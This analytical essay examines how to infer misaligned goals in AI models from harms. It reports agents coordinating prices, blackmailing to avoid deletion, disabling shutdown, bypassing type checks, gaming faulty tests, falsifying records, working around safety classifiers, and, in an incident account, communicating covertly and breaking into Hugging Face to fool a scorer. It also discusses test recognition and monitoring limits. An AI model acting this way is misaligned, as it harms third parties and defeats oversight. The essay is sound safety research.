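The simplest answer is that the agents were pursuing profit, as instructed. When the same sellers compete repeatedly, high prices can be the most profitable policy if each seller expects a price cut to start a price war. Fish and colleagues tested whether this expectation affected the agents' prices. They went back to points in finished runs, replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose a price again. Prices rose by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's mark-up, and fell by about as much when the sentence was about undercutting the competitor instead. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes, but this can't explain why the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions.

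The model's wish to avoid price wars could still be either a means to profit or a goal in itself. Keppo and colleagues' short-sighted agents help to distinguish the two, because their instructions gave no reason for high prices. If the model had its own goal of keeping prices high, we would expect some sign of it in these agents, but their average price was 1.47, exactly the competitive level. This is good evidence against such a goal in that model, but weak evidence about other models.

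A smaller model from the same family gave a stranger result. Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, used the same benchmark prices as Fish and colleagues and changed the instructions:

| Instructions | Average price | Profit (0 = competitive, 1 = monopoly) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| Maximise profit, with explicit encouragement to collude | 1.78 | 0.61 |
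| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 |

An observer who knew only that prices were above 1.47 could not tell which agents were told to collude, because the likelihood ratio of a high price is close to 1. Profits are more informative. Agents told to avoid collusion charged so much that they lost sales, which looks more like confusion than deliberate collusion. Riemer and colleagues interpret this result in much the same way, and found that similar instructions worked better on GPT-5.4.

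They still conclude that reasoning models are "predisposed" to collude, and want firms to certify such models before using them to make market decisions. The word is fair if it describes how the models tend to behave when their job is to make money, but misleading if it suggests they have a goal of their own, contrary to their instructions.

The word "collusion" can cause the same confusion. Fish and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" for any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without humans designing them to do so. Under that definition, a finding of collusion implies nothing about aims. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term because of its legal meaning.

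Sometimes there is direct evidence of an aim. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the company Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated business and later written "my pricing coordination worked". The agent was clearly trying to coordinate prices, and its notes are far stronger evidence of this than the prices alone would have been. But it may have done so only to make money, so the notes are better evidence of one instance's plan than of what the model would pursue under other instructions.

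### Hindsight, and the case for judging by consequences

These experiments support Großmann's claim that harmful outcomes cannot by themselves establish misalignment, at least if "establish" means "prove". Outcomes can still be evidence. In the Bayesian example, one harm raised the probability of a bad goal from 5 to 49 per cent. But that calculation assumed that someone had chosen in advance which harm to look for, and Großmann's comparison with negligence law is most useful here. To avoid hindsight, someone looking for a bad goal should decide what would count as a sign of it before looking at what happened.

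Suppose one observer predicts that a bad goal would raise appliance prices. As before, the rise is 90 per cent likely with a bad goal and 5 per cent likely without one, so if prices go up the likelihood ratio is 18. A second observer makes no prediction but watches twenty unrelated measures of how society is doing, each with a 5 per cent chance of getting worse for ordinary reasons, and treats any decline as a sign of a bad goal. Without a bad goal, at least one measure will get worse 64 per cent of the time. With a bad goal that makes one of them 90 per cent likely to get worse, this happens 96 per cent of the time. The ratio is now only 1.5, and the probability of a bad goal is back down to 7 per cent, even though both observers might point to the same rise in appliance prices.

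A natural reply to Großmann is that harmful consequences are part of what "misaligned" means. There is good reason to use the word this way. If only intentions counted, a company that wanted nothing but people's attention could call its product aligned whatever it did to them. Counting consequences also lets the residents of area B call the policing software misaligned without knowing anything about how it works.

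But this view has problems. Misalignment stops being a property of the model. Bichler and colleagues' agents would be misaligned when they saw detailed price histories and aligned when they saw summaries, even though their weights would be the same. Nobody can say when the verdict is final either, because, according to Großmann, there is no natural point at which to stop counting consequences. Reaching a verdict may also require knowledge that nobody has. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. If a new pathogen turns out to rely on a similar interaction, the same help could become dangerous. And if AI changes what people value, it also changes the standard by which they judge its consequences.

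Negligence law partly avoids this problem because it counts the consequences that a person could have foreseen. The first designers of policing software may not have foreseen the feedback loop, but a company that sold the same software after Ensign and colleagues published their work would not have that excuse. Similarly, Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who asks a chatbot whether it would collude, is told that it would not, and uses it in good faith to set prices. That merchant would be harder to excuse today. But these are judgements about people, and we can make them without deciding what goals the software has.

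### When a social pattern is strong evidence

A pattern in society is strong evidence of a bad goal when it would be very unlikely without one. The best candidate is a harm that appears wherever one version of a model is used, even when operators have different incentives. Suppose the appliance sellers switch to a new version on different dates, and each seller's prices rise within a week of the switch and fall again if the seller switches back. Changes in demand or costs are unlikely to match those dates. If prices also rise at a charity that uses the same version with its own software and instructs it to sell at cost, an instruction to seek profit can't explain the charity's increase.

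The pattern can be strong evidence of a bad goal even if a model with such a goal would not be likely to show it. If the pattern would appear half the time with a bad goal and 1 per cent of the time without one, the likelihood ratio is 50, and observing the pattern raises a 5 per cent prior probability of a bad goal to about 72 per cent.

The remaining possibility is that the new version has a defect and simply misreads costs. Riemer and colleagues' results show how hard it can be to tell a defect from a goal. Their agents charged 1.32 on average for a product that cost 1 even when told to minimise the price, and made a small profit on average even when told to minimise profit. The researchers suspect an implicit bias towards staying profitable, and a bias that persists against instructions is the kind of tendency the fourth premise requires. But when the same model received the pricing task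 as an abstract maths problem, it charged 2.83 and made less money than it would have at the competitive price, so it may just be erratic and bad at setting prices.

A goal and a defect lead to different predictions. If the charity capped its prices, a model whose goal was more revenue might start adding delivery fees, but we wouldn't expect them from a model that misread costs. Price statistics can't distinguish the two, so investigators would have to test the model itself under changed conditions.

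### Inferring good goals from an absence of harm

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model has good goals because it has done no visible harm. The same formula applies, with the probability of no harm in place of the probability of harm. In the first example, the chance of seeing no harm was 10 per cent with a bad goal and 40 per cent without one. The likelihood ratio is 0.25, so seeing no harm lowers the probability of a bad goal from 5 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

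A clean record is good evidence against a bad goal only if such a goal would probably have caused harm by now. If a model has had few opportunities to cause harm, the chance that it would have done so might be 10 per cent with a bad goal and 5 per cent without one. A clean record is then 90/95 times as likely with a bad goal as without one, so it lowers the probability of a bad goal only from 5 per cent to 4.7 per cent.

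Keppo and colleagues' table contains an example that involves a tendency rather than a goal. Someone who saw only the market with five patient sellers would have found prices 3 per cent above the competitive level and might have called the agents harmless. Yet two copies of the same model, given the same instructions, raised prices by 22 per cent. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) make the general point in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that negative behaviour in a system's components does not always have a negative effect on the whole. Every seller can have a tendency to keep prices high, and prices can still stay close to the competitive level because there are too many sellers.

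Which harm people measure also matters. When Riemer and colleagues told their agents to avoid collusion and added Wikipedia's definition of a cartel, average profits were almost exactly at the competitive level. A regulator who monitored only profits would have seen nothing wrong, but buyers were paying 2.07, more than a monopolist would charge.

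## How investigators establish that a harmful act came from a bad goal

If the records are good enough, an investigator who suspects a model of having a bad goal can put it back in the same situation hundreds of times and change one detail each time, which a detective can't do with a human suspect. Researchers began to call this kind of work "model forensics" in 2026. The post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* makes the general case for this work, and the research paper behind the post, *Model Incrimination*, tries out the methods in six environments where models do something worrying.

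### Mistake or misalignment

Suppose a company finds that one of its coding agents has deleted the code that monitors it. The agent may have been confused, perhaps while trying to make a program run faster. In that case, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them would solve the problem. But if the agent meant to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter, and the company needs much more expensive protection. Anthropic similarly asks in its own audits whether the model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and went ahead.

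Investigators can rarely tell from a harmful act alone whether it came from a bad goal. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten worrying behaviours for which researchers later found more innocent explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after testers had planted defamatory claims about Anthropic in the real ones. This looked like deception, but Anthropic found that the model had taken the planted text for an attack, and it had been trained to ignore such attacks. In another, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when instructed not to. This looked like self-preservation, but it stopped when researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths.

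Some of the ten explanations are not very comforting. For example, Claude Mythos Preview took aggressive actions that users would not have endorsed because its drive to finish their tasks outweighed its concern about the risks. This explanation rules out a plot against the user, but a model with that drive could still do a lot of damage. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that researchers find worrying behaviour by deliberately searching for it, so nobody knows how common it is in ordinary use.

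The record of an act may not reveal the motive behind it. In one exercise, researchers asked a model to pay back a friend, but secretly instructed it to send the money to an address that differed from the friend's by one letter. They then let another model make the payment honestly, and changed the friend's address to the wrong one everywhere in that model's context. Both models now appear to send money to the same wrong address, but only the first had a reason to. The investigator has to incriminate the first model and clear the second.

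### Reading, changing and predicting

In *Model Incrimination*, researchers first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and form hypotheses about its motive. They then test these hypotheses, mainly by changing the prompt or the environment and running the model again. Since nobody can look up the true motive, the paper's standard of proof is agreement between independent experiments.

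Aditya and Gerson take both steps in *Why did my model do that*. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment for a company in Myanmar. The files included a legal review showing that the company's main client used the product for mass surveillance. The model added warnings about this to the email in 65 per cent of runs. It never did so when the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane.

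The model's written reasoning contained several possible motives, including concern for human rights, fear of breaking the law and a wish to protect investors. Aditya and Gerson removed the material that supported each one. Removing the ethical material cut the rate from 65 to 35 per cent, roughly three times the effect of any other single change. The rate fell to about 3 per cent only when they removed several kinds of material together. The written reasoning often included many motives at once, and the most frequent one did not have the largest effect.

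The recipient also mattered. The model gave warnings in 88 per cent of runs when the email went to the company's board, but in only 29 per cent when it went to a reporter, 23 per cent for a regulator and 11 per cent for landlords. A model that cared only about ethics would presumably have told the regulator more often. Attributing a good goal to a model therefore requires the same kind of evidence as attributing a bad one.

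The second step works best when a hypothesis leads to a definite prediction. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* judges an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. For example, if a model made a coding error because some parameter names were misleading, renaming them should prevent the error. An explanation that fits the original act but doesn't help predict anything else may be merely plausible.

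Changing one factor at a time can mislead investigators. A factor may seem to have no effect because a stronger one hides it. In the email experiment, moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it lowered the rate of warnings after Aditya and Gerson had removed several other factors. Researchers may also remove a factor only partly, or change a second one by accident.

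Researchers gave Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model than K2.5, a set of sample maths problems and asked it to write a prompt that would make an older model better at maths in general. It often copied the answers to the sample problems into the prompt. It stopped when the software made it write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The researchers concluded that the model had shown poor judgement rather than an intention to cheat. But reporting on itself every turn might also have suggested to the model that somebody was checking, and a model that cheats only when it thinks nobody is looking would have stopped too.

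### Blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1

Researchers have put models in fictional situations where they face deletion and have an opportunity to blackmail the person responsible. A model that does so seems to want to survive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment in which Hopman and colleagues removed one instruction from the prompt, which told the model to analyse its situation and what this meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that instruction, the rate of blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86 to 18 per cent.

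Most of the blackmail therefore depended on a sentence the testers wrote. This harmless-looking instruction implies that the model has goals and draws attention to the threat against them. The second premise of the harm-to-goal inference fails for most of the 86 per cent, because the same model usually did not blackmail anyone when given a different prompt.

This doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.1 had no wish to survive. The instruction might have given the model a new aim or prompted it to act on one it already had. In a separate experiment, Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in a model's reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it went on to blackmail, which counts against the second possibility. But neither experiment explains the remaining 18 per cent, and a model that blackmailed people that often in such situations would still be dangerous to use.

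### Kimi K2 Thinking and the type errors

In the Kimi case, the researchers went further. They tried to find the model's motive, and then whether it knew it was doing something wrong. They asked Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check for type errors to a software library and then save one small file. A type error occurs when a program uses the wrong kind of data, such as text where it needs a number. The library already contained many type errors, so the new check stopped the model from saving its file. The model could fix them all, which was tedious, or get around the check, which violated its instructions. It got around the check in 13 per cent of runs.

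The model's written reasoning often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", which suggested laziness. If laziness was the cause, the model should cheat less when it had less work to avoid. The researchers reduced the number of errors, and the rate of evasion fell smoothly. They also considered whether the model sincerely thought it wasn't supposed to fix the errors. In that case, it should sometimes have said so when they described the situation as somebody else's and asked for advice, but it never did.

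To test whether Kimi K2 Thinking knew that the user would disapprove of its cheating, investigators let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. The narrower review would hide the cheating. If the model wanted to hide it, it should have chosen the narrower review more often after cheating than after doing the work properly, but it did not.

The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They qualified the second conclusion because the model might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice of review, or been willing to cut corners but not to hide it. Some of its reasoning also suggested that it had convinced itself its own approach was more proper than the user's. The smooth fall in evasion is good evidence for laziness because laziness predicted it and the main rival explanation didn't. The absence of a cover-up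 is much weaker evidence against misalignment, since a misaligned model could easily have passed that test.

This case also shows that identifying a model's goal doesn't establish that the model is misaligned. Even if laziness explained the model's behavior in many other tasks, the model would be misaligned only if it knew that the user would object.

### When confusion becomes an excuse

Innocent explanations need testing as well. In a reply to *Why did my model do that*, one researcher complains that people extremely often object to evidence of misalignment by saying "the model is confused", and believes the post is wrong to apply this objection to o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The researcher adds that o3 consistently recognised that it could get away with misbehaviour by appearing confused. When o3 graded its own transcripts, it wrongly concluded that obviously nobody would believe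 it had merely been confused.

The usual test for confusion is to make the instructions clearer and see whether the behaviour stops. If it continues, confusion is a poor explanation. If it stops, the result is harder to interpret, because a misaligned model may also stop when it can no longer use unclear instructions as an excuse. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* predicts that more capable models will misbehave mainly when they have such an excuse. It would therefore help to repeat the test with the original vague instructions and vary something that matters only to a model with a bad goal, such as whether anyone will check the work.

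### The Hugging Face incident: who took part

Each of these experiments concerns a single instance. In July 2026, a much larger case tested how well people can infer a model's goals from the conduct of a group. OpenAI had intended the agents in its cybersecurity evaluations to work in isolation, but many of them found a way to communicate and went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main published accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an independent report by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

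OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had not planned to release, and nearly all the others were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

Estimates of how willing the agents were to attack depend on which agents are counted. About 2 per cent of the roughly 30,000 agents launched joined the attack. Among agents that used the message board at any time, 58 per cent joined, and among the 533 active on the board while the attack was growing fastest, over 90 per cent did. All three figures are correct, so someone could defend or condemn the model by quoting only the lowest or the highest.

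The lowest figure understates the model's willingness because most of the agents never found the board and so never faced the choice. The highest figure overstates it because the agents that found the board were not a random sample. They were usually looking for a way to cheat when they found it, usually because their task was impossible.

OpenAI's figures show how strong this selection was. The evaluation had 898 tasks, and before the incident no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. These made up 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task from the unsolved group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

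(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The agents that drove the incident had also done an unusually large amount of reasoning on their tasks, and OpenAI found that they rarely gave up.

Selection explains why these agents were on the board, but it doesn't excuse them. An agent with an impossible task could have said so, and people will also give agents impossible tasks in ordinary use. The 700 attackers are much better evidence of what this model does when it is stuck and can talk to other agents than of what it does in general.

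### What the other agents changed

Deployments of one model can be treated as independent observations only if they don't influence each other, and on the message board they did. Only about 20 per cent of active agents were taking part in the attack until one agent showed that it could work. Participation then climbed quickly to over 90 per cent, although the weights were the same throughout. The 700 attackers therefore don't count as 700 independent observations, because many of them joined after seeing what the others had done.

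OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated and reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission and carried on, though no human had authorised anything. The first agent seems to have had a poor sense of who could give it orders. That fault can do as much damage as a malicious goal, but it needs a different remedy. OpenAI has begun to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

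Some agents refused. One called the activity "clearly unethical" and stayed out of it. Another rejected a proposal to email the owner of a dataset, and a few took destructive action themselves to stop the transfer of private data. Not many agents can have refused at the height of the attack, when over 90 per cent of active agents joined.

The refusals are still informative because nearly all the agents were copies of one model. They show that the model could recognise the attack as wrong, which makes it less likely that the others joined out of ignorance. They are also evidence against the weights containing a fixed aim of attacking Hugging Face, since copies with the same weights refused. Experiments that compare single agents with teams can separate the influence of peers from a model's own tendencies more clearly than a real incident can.

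OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while it works on the same evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that normally surround it in ChatGPT. OpenAI's summary doesn't name the model. The setting made a large difference, much as the removed instruction did in the blackmail experiment, but the result doesn't show that the tendency had gone. If a model compromised infrastructure in 20 per cent of runs without these protections and 0.2 per cent with them, a million runs with them would still produce about 2,000 cases.

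### What the investigators concluded about motive

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their task. The agents joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score. But the agents recruiting them often chose volunteers with little budget left, so the sacrifice may have been small.

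According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the evaluation's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many of them already had the answer to their task, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained it in the approved way. OpenAI says that its scorer made no such check and that the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

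Nobody could have worked out the agents' goal from the damage alone. Early reports said that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their tasks, a sensible guess that was close to the truth. But an outsider who knew only that hundreds of AI agents had broken into a company might just as reasonably have suspected that they were trying to steal its data or escape human control.

By the definition used here, this was misalignment rather than a mistake, at least for the agents whose reasoning shows that they knew they were breaking the rules. The instructions clearly allowed only one method of solving each task. The model's goal is less certain. It may want to pass the test by any available means, or it may readily adopt whatever project other agents are pursuing. Both explanations fit the evidence well. To find out which matters more, researchers would need to test the model on impossible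 tasks without peers and on possible tasks with misbehaving peers.

Wijk and colleagues could not run such experiments because they had no access to the internal research model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had none either. They worked at OpenAI for six days with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They warn that it often took the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified, although all the cases they detected were small tests.

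### What lay outside the investigation

The investigators answered seven questions, which they had agreed with OpenAI:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
- Did separate instances collaborate?
- Did the nature of the evaluation contribute to the misbehaviour?

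OpenAI asked for the last of these. The other six resemble questions that METR had proposed on 28 July 2026 for an outside investigation of such an incident. METR had also proposed asking whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. All three questions were outside the investigation's scope, as were the earlier incidents during training and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

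These omissions matter a lot for attributing a goal, because the investigators could study the agents in only one situation. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* welcomed the investigation but complained that the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. The complaint is fair, although the investigators acknowledge both limits in the report.

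Some evidence points to a broader pattern. In May 2026, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from several developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. To trace the cause of such incidents, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models, interview staff and search the training data. For a more thorough inquiry, it suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

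OpenAI found that attempts to probe hidden files and network settings became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised communication also increased, and OpenAI believes this began when models generalised from legitimate teamwork training. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* had already described the incident as a sign of "goal misgeneralization", in which a model learns a goal that produced good results in training but differs from the one its developers intended. OpenAI's findings make this plausible but don't prove it, because nobody has trained the same model without those experiences and compared the two.

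The incident probably had several causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* groups possible causes by whether they lie in the system (such as its training data), in its context, or in its cognition (such as misunderstanding a request). Training that rewarded cheating belongs in the first group, impossible tasks and insistent peers in the second, and the agents' false belief about the scorer in the third. Only some of these causes are reasons to say the model had a bad goal.

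### Evidence that would support attributing a goal

Here are the main kinds of evidence, roughly from strongest to weakest.

1. **Correct predictions in new situations.** The best evidence comes when investigators say in advance what a model with the goal would do, change the task, the instructions and the available means, and turn out to be right where rival explanations are wrong. Several tests with different weaknesses are much better than one. But a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and when a prediction fails it can be hard to know whether the hypothesis or the test was at fault.

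2. **Changes to the original situation.** Removing one feature and running the model again can show what the behaviour depended on, as in the blackmail case. This requires a full transcript, a copy of the files the model was using and the model itself. If it dealt with live services on the internet, investigators may have to simulate them. Many incidents can't be rerun at all, and a successful rerun shows only what mattered in that setting.

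3. **Concealment from people who would object.** A model that hides an act probably has some idea that it is wrong. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks that included a faulty test. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated to pass it in all 120 runs and never explained the problem. Kimi K3 cheated in 83 runs, but in 70 of these it explained the problem and asked the team to correct the test. Openness like this is reassuring, but the mere absence of a cover-up is weak evidence, as the type errors showed. The target of the deception matters too: in the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that planned to falsify their records wrote about fooling the automated scorer and not about fooling people.

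4. **Reasoning written at the time.** This can reveal both an aim and an awareness of wrongdoing, and it is the best source of hypotheses. But it may not describe what actually produced the behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found misleading reasoning in leading models even when nobody had tried to provoke it. According to research reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026), reasoning models tend to be more faithful than other models, but faithfulness also depends on the task.

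5. **Training records.** If training repeatedly rewarded a behaviour, a goal that produces it becomes more plausible. The records show where a goal could have come from, but to show that it did come from there, researchers would have to train a model again without the suspect material.

6. **Many instances doing the same thing.** This is strong evidence of a tendency if the instances worked separately in varied settings. It is much weaker if they copied one another or all had the same impossible task.

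7. **What the model says it would do.** When *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* put 200 hypothetical dilemmas to Kimi K3, it never chose a shortcut. It then cheated in 69 per cent of the real tasks.

8. **The harm itself.** Hugging Face would have had to repair much the same damage whether the agents had wanted its data, its money or a better test score.

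## From clean tests to a safe deployment: the argument examined

The second observer's argument about the appliance market is one case of a general argument, which needs six premises:

1. The tests resemble real use.
2. The model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.
3. Failures are rare enough, given how often people will use the model.
4. If each instance behaves well, many instances together will too.
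5. The people and institutions around the model do not change in response to it.
6. The testers looked for the harms that matter.

A developer can support the first three by testing a single model more thoroughly. The other three also depend on what surrounds the model.

### Tests that differ from ordinary use

Many safety tests consist of one question and one answer. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, point out that a system can pass such tests and still fail in a long conversation, where a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking steps and learn from each refusal how to word the next attempt. If an assistant saves notes from one conversation and reads them in later ones, a false or malicious note can also affect its work long after the first conversation ends. Testers will not see this if the assistant starts every trial with an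 empty memory.

A mismatch between testing and deployment can also make a model look worse than it is in use. Anthropic released one set of weights in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports that Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did better when testers added the safety instructions it is given in Anthropic's own chat service. We can't tell from either result how the same weights would behave in another company's software with different instructions.

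### Models that recognise a test

A model can behave differently in a test only if there are clues that it is a test. To find out how often there are such clues, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models doing ordinary work. They showed the records to 12 models and asked each up to five questions about whether a record came from a test.

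Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of ordinary work. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than the same company's older models.

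These results come from models that were asked, so they don't show how often a model considers whether it is being tested when nobody asks, or whether it then acts differently. The models may also have relied on format, since most of the tests were short chats while the ordinary work included many coding sessions. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that format matters a lot for smaller open models. The best score among their 37 models was 0.714 on ordinary transcripts. It was 0.622 on prompts whose format no longer gave away their purpose, and some models that had done well fell to chance. For the safety of a deployment, though, it hardly matters whether a model understands that it is taking a test or only reacts to the layout of the question, because either way its behaviour in tests may not carry over to ordinary use.

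Nayan and colleagues also measured behaviour by giving 35 open models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and varying the wording around each request. Another language model judged whether the replies complied.

| Wording added to the request | Average rate of compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| A grader will assess the reply | 13.2% |
| This is a real situation | 12.2% |

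The models complied with harmful requests about a quarter less often when told that somebody would grade them, so a developer whose tests mentioned a grader would have reported a lower rate than one whose tests did not. But the models were safer still when told that the situation was real, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they behaved well only for examiners. Perhaps any reminder that the answer matters makes these models more careful. If so, the worrying case is ordinary use, where people rarely include such a reminder.

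The effects varied widely around the averages. Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and wording had a statistically significant effect, but some of those effects were large. Qwen2-7B's compliance rose by 30 percentage points when the wording made the situation hypothetical. A test can therefore also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it has realised that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

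The best figures for a larger commercial model come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5. In about 6 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model remarked that it might be in a test. Anthropic says that such awareness has so far had "only modest behavioral effects". But the remarks generally came in the most extreme scenarios, which are the tests that matter most. If, for example, ten transcripts in every hundred involved such scenarios and all six remarks came from those ten, the model would have recognised 60 per cent of them as tests. It may also have recognised other tests without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that in all six models it examined, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using only the model's internal activity.

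More realistic tests seem to help. Sonnet 5 could tell wholly invented conversations from real ones, but on some of Anthropic's measures it could not distinguish real conversations from scenarios the auditors had built from real coding sessions.

### No failures in 10,000 trials

Let's now assume that the tests are realistic and that the model can't recognise them. A developer runs 10,000 trials and sees no failures. It is tempting to conclude that the model never fails, but a rare failure could easily have escaped notice. If the model fails in a share p of uses, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean result at least 5 per cent of the time is the solution of

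(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 10,000 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is 3/10,000, or 0.03 per cent. If people use the model 100 million times a day, a rate of 0.03 per cent means 30,000 failures a day.

The figure of 30,000 is an upper limit, not an estimate. The clean tests are consistent with any number of daily failures from zero up to that limit. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million clean trials, equal to three days of real use.

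The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that testers drew them at random from real use, that they noticed every failure, and that the failure rate stays the same after release. Suppose the 10,000 trials are 100 scenarios, each in 100 wordings, and the wording does not affect the model's behaviour. The developer has only 100 independent trials, and the limit rises to 3 per cent, or 3 million failures a day. If the trials are independent but testers miss half of the failures, the limit doubles to 60,000 a day.

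Tests that differ from real use can also work in the developer's favour, because testers usually concentrate on situations where a model might do something wrong. If only one use in a thousand is like this, and the model can't fail in the rest, 100 million uses a day contain 100,000 opportunities to fail. After 10,000 clean trials of exactly those situations, the limit is 0.03 per cent of 100,000, or 30 failures a day. It is therefore as important to know how testers chose their trials as how many they ran.

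Monitoring a model in use avoids some of these difficulties because the cases are real. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company, it found that in rare cases the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and in even rarer cases it launched other agents with permission checks switched off. These made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses. At 100 million responses a day, that rate would allow up to 10,000 cases daily. According to Anthropic, the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. The public may give the model quite different work than Anthropic's staff do, so the rate outside the company could be higher or lower.

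Großmann argues that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough at this scale. He adds that one failure can lead to others if an agent copies itself, and that competition may favour systems that do better by departing from their developers' intentions. He accepts that many applications don't need perfect behaviour. How low the failure rate must be depends on what goes wrong. Leaking 30,000 medical records a day would do far more harm than producing 30,000 clumsy translations.

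### Acceptable acts that do harm together

Even a failure rate of zero leaves open what a large number of good answers will add up to. Imagine a company whose AI assistants may reveal average salaries but never an individual's. In May, one instance tells an employee that the average in a team of ten is £50,000. In June, after one person has left, another instance says that the average for the remaining nine is £48,000. If nobody's pay has changed, anyone with both answers can work out that the person who left earned £68,000:

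10 × £50,000 − 9 × £48,000 = £68,000

Neither instance broke the rule. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) lists leaks of this kind among the risks of systems in which language models exchange messages. Each model can enforce its own limits while the combined outputs reveal what the limits were supposed to protect. The paper classifies risks conceptually and reports no new experiments, so it doesn't measure how common such leaks are.

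Großmann gives an example in which the harm comes from outside the system. A small group of hackers can break into familiar software but doesn't know the technology its target is built on. An AI model explains the target's architecture, interprets its logs and helps to adapt existing code. Honest programmers ask for such help every day, but together these answers may give the group what it lacked. A developer could catch some cases by testing whole sequences of requests instead of single ones. That would be much less useful if the hackers divided the requests between several accounts, because no instance would then have enough information about the plan to refuse.

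### Institutions that relied on effort

Commenting on a proposed regulation, appealing against a decision or requesting public records takes time. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, argue that public offices rely on this effort to keep the number of submissions within what their staff can read. This could fail even before AI. After the 2020 US election, activists sent local offices so many records requests that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move substantial staff time from running elections to finding documents. With a language model, one person can produce thousands of different, plausible submissions at almost no cost, and agencies often have a legal duty to process them.

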